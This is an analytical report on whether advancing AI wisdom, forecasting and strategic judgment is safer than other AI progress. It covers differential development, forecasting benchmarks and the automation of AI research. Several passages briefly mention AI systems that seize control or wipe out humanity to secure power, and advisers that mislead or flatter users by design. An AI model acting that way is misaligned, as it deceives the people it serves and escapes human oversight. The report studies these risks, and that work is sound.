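# Is it safer to advance AI wisdom and strategic judgment than other AI capabilities?

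## What does it mean for an AI capability to be differentially safe?

Differential technological development means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy in *Existential Risks* (2002), with nanotechnology and biological weapons among his main examples. Some researchers now apply it to different parts of artificial intelligence. They want AI that forecasts, advises and reasons well to arrive before AI with more dangerous skills, because people will need good judgment to get through the transition to advanced AI. Others answer that good judgment helps with nearly every goal, including reckless ones, and that improving it may amount to making AI more powerful. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what makes an advance safe. Two people can agree on every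 fact and still give opposite answers if one compares the advance with no advance and the other compares it with ordinary AI progress.

### Why the order matters

The idea is far older than the name. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg suggests the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, as a possible early case. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states, and they spread knowledge of defensive warfare to threatened cities, hoping to make aggression impractical.

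Bostrom arrived at his version because he doubted that bans would work. He wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that with something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach could end humanity. But he thought people could affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce hazards from other technologies. In biology, that means developing vaccines, sensors and protective gear ahead of weapons. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this gives up on bans too quickly, since an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a door lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

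Protections take time to build. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes a version of its model in which a technology starts in a bad state and may move to a good one, at a rate that falls (or at least never rises) as the technology's scale grows. Harms are then easier to fix while the technology is small, so going slowly gives people time to learn whether it is dangerous and to repair it if it is. The order in which technologies arrive matters even if all of them will eventually exist. A vaccine that arrives a year before the pathogen is far more valuable than one that arrives a year after. Bostrom considered and rejected the common objection that steering is futile because any feasible technology will eventually be developed, as *differential technological development*, an introduction to the concept on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes.

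Later writers widened the idea beyond devices. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues recast it as a principle for research funders and regulators, citing the preferential treatment of low-emission technologies as an existing application. In their post announcing the preprint, they saw merit in also counting methods, techniques and institutional design as technology. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had gone further in 2012 with "differential intellectual progress", which means putting progress on risk-reducing ideas ahead of progress on risk-increasing ones. For AI, they wanted work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety to outpace work on capability.

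Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, extends this to cover philosophical reflection, social science and institutions for cooperation. He also considers the ratio of a society's wisdom to its technology. He argues that if people in the Middle Ages had raced to the verge of building general AI, their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly along the way, but they would still have made worse decisions than people with centuries more experience. On this view, a society can grow wiser every year and still become less safe if its technology grows faster than its wisdom.

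### Wise advisers and wise agents

In April 2024, Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* used a working definition of wisdom as "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". The rest of this report uses "AI wisdom" in that sense, whether an AI system uses the wisdom itself or passes it on as advice.

Cotton-Barratt's example of something smart but unwise is a plan full of clever steps, each following sensibly from the last, that together lose sight of the original goal and end up working against it. For example, a health ministry that wants fewer malaria deaths might decide to hand out bed nets, then to track the number of nets, then to favour districts where delivery is cheap, and then to drop the remote districts that drag down the figures. Each step makes sense given the last, but the remote districts are where the deaths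 occur. A planner with more raw ability might carry out each step better and reach the wrong outcome sooner. Wisdom in Cotton-Barratt's sense also includes noticing that an old way of dividing up a problem had a bad assumption built into it.

Strategic judgment is skill at choosing goals and long-term plans when other actors respond and feedback is slow, as in diplomacy, business or war. It overlaps with wisdom, but it is easier to imagine someone using it against others.

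Cotton-Barratt lists errors by both people and machines that better automated thinking might prevent. People make choices they later regret, and experience will help them less in the unfamiliar situations they will face as AI develops. Trusted advice could lower their error rate. An AI tool of this kind is a decision aid, which informs or advises a person who still makes the choice. It helps only if that person asks the right question, believes the answer and acts on it. Belief may be the weak point, because the sort of intuition that makes advice wise is hard for anyone else to check.

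The other possibility is an AI agent that acts wisely by itself. Cotton-Barratt's extreme case is a system that wipes out humanity to secure its own power and later, on reflection, wishes it had not. A wiser system might have stopped before acting. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) treats wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that can't be solved by calculation, because values conflict or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. Some of the strategies are rules of thumb that propose an answer. Others manage those rules by seeking missing information, choosing between rules that conflict and checking whether the result is sensible. Humility about one's own knowledge and attention to other people's viewpoints help with all of these tasks. The article argues that AI systems are weakest at managing the rules, and that improving this ability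 would make them more robust, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer.

This opinion article reasons from how wisdom works in people, so the safety benefit is a prediction. One of the article's own examples complicates that prediction. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost and works out what might have caused the defeat. That is wise planning, and it serves whichever candidate hired him. Johnson and colleagues note that most psychological models of wisdom treat concern for the common good as central, but Cotton-Barratt's definition doesn't require it. An agent with bad aims could be very good at avoiding large-scale errors in pursuing them, and a decision aid could help a bad client do the same. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, makes the general point about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.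 He thinks whether such a system obeys people matters less than how much power it gives its user or itself.

### "Isn't this all just AI capabilities work?"

Cotton-Barratt raises this question in the competition announcement, and his answer begins "Maybe!" He grants that wisdom is a type of capability and that high performance at it probably requires general abilities well beyond those of 2024. But he argues that at any given level of general intelligence, a system's wisdom might keep up or lag behind. He worries about a world where automated smart action outpaces automated wise action, and he thinks closing that gap may be, at least partly, a case of differential technological development.

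More wisdom looks better than less if general intelligence is held fixed, but general intelligence doesn't stay fixed during research. If wise AI requires very capable AI, a project to build it may also advance general capabilities, and the added wisdom has to be worth that advance. Determining whether it is requires two separate tests.

An advance passes the absolute test if total risk is lower with it than without it. It passes the relative test if its balance of risk removed and risk added is better than that of general AI progress. The table below uses illustrative risk scores, in points, to show how the two tests can give different results. Each row represents the same amount of research effort.

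| | Risk removed | Risk added | Change in total risk | Absolute test | Relative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance A | 3 | 2 | −1 | passes | passes |
| Advance B | 2 | 3 | +1 | fails | passes |
| General AI progress | 2 | 4 | +2 | fails | (the yardstick) |

Cotton-Barratt's defence, if it works, shows that wisdom passes the relative test, but not that it passes the absolute one. How much that matters depends on where the effort comes from. Let *d* be the share of B's effort that would otherwise have gone into general AI progress. B adds 1 point of risk, and the work it displaces would have added 2*d*, so the net change in risk is 1 − 2*d*. B therefore lowers risk if more than half of its researchers and computing power come out of general AI work. If B is funded entirely with new money, *d* is zero and B raises risk by 1 point. *d* could even be negative, if B's success attracts investment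 into AI as a whole. A lowers risk by 1 point even at *d* = 0, when it displaces nothing.

Being "better than ordinary AI progress" is a good argument for moving a researcher between projects inside an AI company, but a much weaker one for founding a new company.

### What would have happened anyway

The net gain from pushing for an advance is smaller if some of that advance would have happened anyway. Suppose four fifths of A would have arrived before the decisions that need it, without any special push. The push is then responsible for only one fifth of the 3 points removed and one fifth of the 2 points added, so its net gain is 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2 points rather than 1.

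Even this calculation assumes that the same share of A's benefit and harm would have come anyway, which may not be true. Good advice only needs to be available when someone has to decide, so getting it two years early may gain nothing. But a tool that speeds up AI research starts doing so as soon as people use it. If four fifths of A's benefit would have come anyway and none of its harm would have, then the push removes 0.6 points of risk and adds 2, and A fails the absolute test badly.

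Nielsen's view of markets helps somewhat in guessing the size of the discount. He argues that markets supply safety well when customers bear the danger immediately and can see it. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer planes. Markets do poorly when harm is slow, diffuse, hard to measure or borne by third parties. By that reasoning, companies will build forecasting tools that help retailers plan their stock even if nobody encourages them, and a funder who pays for such tools changes little. Advice that stops a client from harming strangers in twenty years has a smaller market, so the discount there should be smaller.

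### Filling in the columns

Well-informed people disagree about whether particular advances make the world safer, let alone by how much. Nielsen's examples include the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts thought this seemingly defensive technology would make things more dangerous, because a country that need not fear retaliation is freer to strike first, and the Soviet Union might have acted rashly before the shield was ready. Even vaccines can help an attacker, who can release a disease more freely after immunising their own side. Nielsen concludes that people should regularly re-evaluate such judgments and get independent assessments from varied sources.

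Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to accelerate included superintelligence. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the danger of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that having it early would reduce other risks because it could advise people on policy and speed up defences against nanotechnology. Getting nanotechnology first, he argued, would do little to make superintelligence safer. This is an early form of the hope that wise AI will help people through a dangerous period. Nielsen suspects few people today would accept the argument as stated, and he objects that having superintelligence early makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. Yet he has come to think it at least plausible that using superintelligence to build protections will prove essential.

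For AI judgment, the entries in the "risk removed" column depend on whether people are short of wisdom, which the next section discusses. The sections after that cover the seven ways entries can arise in the "risk added" column. The report then discusses which kinds of judgment to advance first, including the philosopher William MacAskill's list of helpful capabilities.

- Better judgment could speed up AI research itself, by improving the choice of which experiments to run. Tomasik had a broader version of this worry about forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, which he expected to hasten technology in general.
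- It could strengthen misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend.
- Advice could mislead the people who rely on it, through error or by design.
- Reckless actors could gain more from good advice than cautious ones. Tomasik warns against "selective reflectiveness", where the careful slow down to think while those chasing fast breakthroughs keep their pace and win.
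- Sharper forecasts and plans could bring rivals into conflict, for instance by showing one of them a moment when attack would pay.
- They could intensify a race, a competition in which each developer gains by cutting caution to finish first.
- A small group with the best adviser could use it to gain lasting control that nobody else can check.

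## Is humanity short of wisdom rather than capability?

The hope for AI wisdom rests on a claim about scarcity. If people are about to have more technical power than they can handle well, a little more judgment should do more good than a little more power. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. AI will give people abundant technical power.
2. The worst outcomes would come from bad choices about how to use, share or restrain that power.
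3. Human judgment and institutions will speed up far less than technology.
4. So an extra unit of judgment is worth more than an extra unit of capability.

Judgment and capability have no common unit, so it helps to read the conclusion that humanity is short of wisdom rather than capability as a claim about where a research team's next year of work would do the most good. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that better judgment changes what people do. People can see the right course but fail to carry it out, or prefer another.

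An invented example shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose a society faces 20 decisions, and getting any one of them badly wrong is a disaster. With a 1% chance of error each time, it gets through all 20 about 82% of the time. If haste raises the chance of error to 3%, that falls to 54%. Halving the error rate would raise it to 74%. But suppose the errors come equally from leaders who don't see the right course, leaders who see it but can't carry it out, and leaders who see it but gain by doing something else. Advice that halves only the first kind of error lowers the error rate to 2.5%. The society then gets through 60% of the time, and the gain is less than a third of what halving all the errors would bring.

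### A century of change in ten years

Tomasik uses the example of medieval people on the verge of building AI to ask whether a given rise in economic output brings more wisdom when it comes quickly or slowly. He suggests slower may be better, by analogy with crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly.

He also gives reasons for doubt. Conditions are fairly good now, and a long wait might run into another Cold War. Slow growth could itself lead to wars, which could set off an AI arms race. The example also depends on his belief that understanding and institutions improve almost steadily over history. Someone who thinks they swing back and forth would expect to gain less from extra centuries.

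In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends allow the number of AI "researchers" to grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI research effort matches human effort, they expect the total to grow fast enough to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. The estimate extends trends that held up to early 2025, and they expect fields with slow or costly experiments, such as drug development, to lag behind mathematics and computer science.

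MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the effect on decision-making by imagining the years 1925 to 2025 compressed into one decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a course "filled with far more risks". History would take the same path if everything, including human thought, sped up equally, but people and institutions would not keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

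MacAskill and Moorhouse list many problems this would bring. Societies would have to deal with AI systems that might seize control, engineered pathogens, insect-sized armed drones, and automated armies that free a ruler from needing supporters. They would also have to decide whether digital beings have rights and who may claim resources in space. Many of these choices would be hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI policy advisers to help governments avoid disastrous miscalculations. But they also expect AI to give power-seeking users better strategic skill than teams of elite human strategists. They count this as a danger, and it is evidence against the bottleneck argument.

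Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, raised the same worry in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. He wrote that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to use it. He imagines 50 million people appearing around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten cognitive actions for every one that anybody else takes. He thinks a competent security official would call this perhaps the most serious threat to national security ever. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei's view is the opinion of someone whose company builds such systems, and he does not measure how mature institutions are.

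### Why not leave the hard choices to later AI?

Even if judgment is scarce now, it may not stay scarce. On one common view, superintelligent AI will either be misaligned and take over, in which case nothing else matters, or be aligned and solve the remaining problems better than anyone could today. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some work, such as searching for new drugs by hand, which has little point if AI will soon do it far faster.

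They reject it for problems that arise, or need work, before superintelligence exists. People could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company, and they would then control any superintelligence that came later. Other problems arise later but need early work because treaties and institutions take years to negotiate. Terms of office also last years, so whoever is in charge when the rapid change starts will probably still be in charge when it matters most.

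Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner no longer has a reason to share. The United States and China could agree today that whichever reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits. A guaranteed 20% of the resources is worth more to each country than a 20% chance of all of them, because the total would be so large that the last few shares would add little.

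For these reasons, MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start building AI tools for reasoning and decision-making now, including assistants that check claims in real time, forecasters, policy advisers and tutors for politicians. Early work could also set the character of later advisers, such as whether they flatter users or challenge them.

Another of their proposals complicates the bottleneck argument. They suggest that faster progress in AI algorithms now could make the later transition gentler. If researchers use up more of the easy software improvements early, there is less room for a sudden leap once AI does the research, and society has good AI advice for longer before the biggest decisions. They leave open whether that extra time would make up for the transition starting sooner.

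### How well people have foreseen AI

Forecasts of AI progress have been poor, which leaves room for better tools to improve them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how well the best AI would do in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the experts' median forecast was 14%, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. An earlier paper by the institute found that experts and superforecasters (the people with the best forecasting records) had also underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

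Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that this happens every year, with both human and AI forecasters. One failure he cites is a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems within the year. These problems are a set of famous open questions in mathematics.

Forecasters don't always err in that direction. In December 2024, a forecaster writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence made predictions for the end of 2025 that somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. That is one person's record on a short list of questions, but it suggests that forecasters don't simply need to raise all their estimates.

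Alexander reports two explanations for the misses. The first is that AI abilities rise together, so several years of underestimates may amount to one large mistake, which even good forecasters will sometimes make. The second is that good forecasters' usual method, which is to start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little, may fail for AI. Reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power, may have worked better. If the second explanation is right, a more accurate forecaster that uses the usual method would help least with AI, which is the subject of the bottleneck argument.

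### How good AI forecasters have become

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. It scores the probabilities they give to future events. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

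In an earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model in the sample, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current news and combines the forecasts of several models.

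People had expected this to happen later than the straight line implied. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that in a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

A finding of "indistinguishable" is only weak evidence of equal accuracy, though. The institute's test gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The p-value for Google DeepMind's entry was 0.14. Neither result rules out a real difference. The institute also last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, and it uses statistical extrapolation to compare those forecasts with AI answers to newer questions. This is the main objection in *Not So Fast*, by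 Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer. In April, the company had pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8.

By July Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions as well. But those questions come with the current market price, and a system can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the results against that price. The benchmark had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Of those with enough finished questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Their near-tie may therefore show that both were close to the market price, which is less impressive than matching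 the best human judgment on questions without a market price.

Live competitions avoid the problem of an old human baseline. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, which might pass them by mid-2027. In July, Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) graphed the best AI systems at roughly 31 points and top professionals at 36, and predicted parity in about six months. The estimate assumed that the software around a model, which finds evidence and organises the work, is worth nine months of model progress. Several people in the field told Alexander that nine months was too low.

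On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Questions included the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat the systems of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the startups calls such wins "exhibition results", although he now thinks AI is close to human performance.

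Alexander's later overview goes further and says that AI equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. A minister deciding whether to sign an AI treaty has a harder question, which is whether signing it would make a catastrophe less likely over the next 20 years. That question is hard for AI forecasters in several ways:

- It is conditional, because it compares a world with the treaty to one without. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts whom Alexander interviewed thought it was still behind the best superforecasters.
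- It is causal. Countries may sign treaties because danger is rising, so treaties could go along with catastrophes that they did nothing to cause. The institute is testing causal forecasts on Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay after changing exactly one thing.
- It is long-term. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check a forecast over many years.
- It is about AI, where forecasters have repeatedly missed.

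There may also be a limit to what anyone can predict. A 2010 study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film takings. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that those percentages understate the gain, because leagues try hard to keep matches uncertain and because the simple models had already captured much of what was predictable. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond human forecasters at about 70%. If it does not, further work on AI forecasting would soon bring little improvement.

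Forecasts on ordinary questions are also becoming cheap. A superforecaster team can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Outside funding would therefore probably do more good on conditional and long-range questions, where forecasts do seem scarce.

### Is the shortage in carrying decisions out?

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks people in the technology industry overrate intelligence. He heard an engineer from a leading AI firm suggest that advanced AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities. But in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Fukuyama writes that people already know what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay for it, unionised workers fear for their jobs, and shopkeepers don't want the street dug up. In some cities, armed gangs resell water at high prices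 and will use violence to keep doing so. A superintelligent machine might understand all these obstacles and still be unable to overcome them.

Fukuyama is arguing against forecasts of explosive economic growth, and he doesn't discuss AI advice on catastrophic risks. His example still weakens the bottleneck argument, because a city with perfect advice would still lack water. One reply is that strategic judgment includes finding a plan that people will accept, such as buying out the workers or digging at night. Good advisers already do this, and better ones might do it more often. But dealing with the gangs also takes police who will carry out the plan, which advice doesn't supply.

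If building things in the physical world is slow, dangerous technology may arrive slowly too. A drone army needs factories just as a water plan needs pipes, so Fukuyama's doubts weaken the forecast of a century's progress in a decade as well as the hope for wisdom. But cyberattacks and mass persuasion rely on software, which he notes spreads easily because it doesn't need new physical devices. Many defences against them depend on laws and public agencies, which seem slow to change, like the water system.

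Some good decisions take little work to carry out. Choosing not to launch a weapon, or not to release an AI model, mostly takes one person or a small group willing to say no. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov had to persuade his captain, who wrongly believed that war had begun, not to fire a nuclear torpedo. Better judgment matters most in cases like his, where the right course is to hold back and the people who recognize this have the authority to do so.

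### Do leaders already know?

If leaders understand the danger and go ahead because they stand to gain, a better adviser won't help much. Amodei's essay is good evidence for this. He calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain, with trillions of dollars a year at stake, and he says US policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals such as limits on chip exports. He regards the risks as serious but builds the technology anyway, partly because he thinks others would build it nearly as fast if his company stopped. A more accurate forecast of the danger would probably change little for someone in his position. Later in 2026 he and others called for a slowdown, but their calls depended on rivals acting together.

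Many other people seem unaware of the risks. Amodei says some US policymakers deny that AI poses any risk at all, and MacAskill and Moorhouse find it remarkable how few important decision-makers have taken in the possibility of very rapid change. Better foresight could help these people if they believed it. But not knowing can also be convenient, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, yet choose advisers largely for acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. They give no figures, but if they are right, part of the shortage is a lack of demand for wisdom, which a better supply won't fix.

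Incentives can depend on foresight. A deal between the United States and China to share the gains from superintelligence is in both countries' interest only before either knows who will win. Leaders who see this in time have a reason to sign that they would lose a few years later. Better judgment can help there without making anyone less selfish. Getting each side to believe that the other will keep its word is a separate problem.

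The early market for AI forecasts fits the view that incentives matter. The co-founder of one startup says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers, because they can act fast when they think there is money in it. Another startup, Mantic, has worked for the British government. A fund that trades on a bad forecast can lose its own money within weeks, which gives it a strong reason to pay for a better one, while a politician who ignores a warning about the next decade may be out of office before anyone finds out whether it was right.

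## Would better judgment in AI speed up AI research?

AI companies choose every day which experiments to run, and a bad choice wastes expensive computing time, so they have a financial reason to want AI with good judgment. An AI system that chose experiments well could speed up research and bring forward the dangerous technology that wise AI is supposed to help people prepare for.

### Why choosing experiments may limit progress

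Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments and ideas to pursue, while engineering is skill at building and running them. Suppose a language model keeps making mistakes in long sums, and there are ten possible explanations. A good engineer can test any of them, but a researcher with taste picks a likely one to test first and drops it quickly if the early results look bad.

An illustrative example shows why taste may matter more once AI does the coding. Treat a team's monthly progress as a product:

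progress = number of experiments × average value of each experiment

Suppose a team's chips can run 100 experiments a month, its programmers can write the code for 90, and each experiment yields 1 point of progress on average. An AI that writes code ten times faster raises progress only from 90 points to 100, because the chips can't run more experiments. Speeding up the coding further adds nothing. But if the team picks experiments that are worth twice as much, progress rises from 100 points to 200.

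Even a fairly crude ability to forecast experimental results is a form of research taste, and it can double the average value of the experiments a team runs. Suppose one idea in ten works, and a forecaster screens 1,000 ideas before anyone tests them. It keeps 80% of the ideas that would work and 35% of those that wouldn't, which leaves 80 good ideas and 315 bad ones. About one in five of the remaining ideas works, so a team that can run 100 experiments gets about 20 successes instead of 10.

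In practice, companies can run more experiments by buying chips, moving chips from other uses, or writing code that needs less computing power per experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 already went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs. It also reports that an attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for scarce chips was inconclusive. The example therefore shows how taste could become the limit, but not how tight that limit is.

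Computing power is only one possible limit on the speed of AI research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the main constraint inside Anthropic has already moved from writing code to human review of it. Reviewing code also takes judgment, though a different kind from deciding what to build.

### How the AI Futures model represents taste

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has built taste into its model of how fast AI will improve. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as full automation of coding and superintelligence. In the model, AI takes over coding first and then the choice of experiments. The second stage works like this:

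1. Research effort equals research taste multiplied by the number of experiments the company can get through, as in the example above.
2. AI's taste improves as its effective compute grows. Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. The model places the AI a certain number of standard deviations above the median human researcher, raises that number in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and converts the result into value with an exponential.
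3. The AI replaces any researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average of what remains. This average rises slowly while the AI is replacing the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the AI's choices.
4. Research effort improves the software, although each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Better software raises effective compute, which improves the AI's taste, and the loop starts again.

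In the model, software efficiency *S* grows at a rate of *S*^(1−β) × research effort, where β measures how much harder progress gets as software improves. If AI makes all the choices and the number of experiments stays fixed, taste grows as some power of *S*, say *S*^*m*, and the proportional growth rate of software scales as *S*^(*m*−β). Progress therefore keeps accelerating if *m* is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

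Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute doubles the value of the AI's choices, so *m* is about 0.3. Once software is ten times better, it improves 26% faster if β is 0.2 and 37% more slowly if β is 0.5. So after coding is fully automated, the speed-up depends on taste improving faster than good ideas run out.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reads the model the same way. Its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) explains that the AI Futures model can forecast a takeoff, meaning the rise from superhuman AI researchers to superintelligence, because superhuman taste drives a second phase of acceleration. METR's simpler model doesn't separate taste from engineering, and the paper offers it only as a guide to when automation will arrive.

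The dates are less certain than the structure. The METR author points out that changing one assumption, about how fast the length of tasks AI can complete will grow, moves the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project had already moved that milestone three to five years later than in its previous model, largely because it now expects less speed-up before coding is fully automated.

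Research taste is harder to measure than coding ability, so the model estimates how fast AI's taste will improve from how fast AI has improved on various other measures. This assumes that taste will improve along with other abilities. If it lags behind, the second phase will start later or be weaker.

### What AI companies have measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where the AI "leads," it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1%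 in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

This is a large change in six months, but Anthropic measured it from its own Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to rate AI work is risky.

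The scale also provides little information about taste below its top level. A person who writes a high-level prompt has already chosen the question. Only at AL5 would an AI find a problem and decide what work it required, as well as develop, test and deploy the solution. The share of work at AL4 could rise to 100% while people still made every important choice about direction.

OpenAI made a similar announcement on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

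Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and notes that OpenAI judged the intern goal by its own metrics. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not whether each agent can replace a researcher. People still decide what needs doing. Both companies' figures fit the first stage of the AI Futures model much better than the second.

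Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, comes closer to testing research taste by comparing Claude with human researchers at making AI research decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. That suggests AI already makes some research choices as well as the company's staff. But Anthropic was again testing its own product, and choosing well at one point in a project may be much easier than steering the project for a week.

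### When agents had to steer a whole project

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table has changed from the data a model is used to. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

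The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips for its experiments and web access. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference reviewers would. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed collaborators beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the human authors' early approaches.

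The agents struggled to test and revise those ideas. They dismissed ambitious hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI systems that reviewed the drafts pointed out many of the faults the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again with a different approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

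These failures look a lot like Cotton-Barratt's example of smart but unwise planning, in which a health ministry counted bed nets. Here, an agent's first idea fails a weak test, and the agent then writes a careful paper about a less interesting idea.

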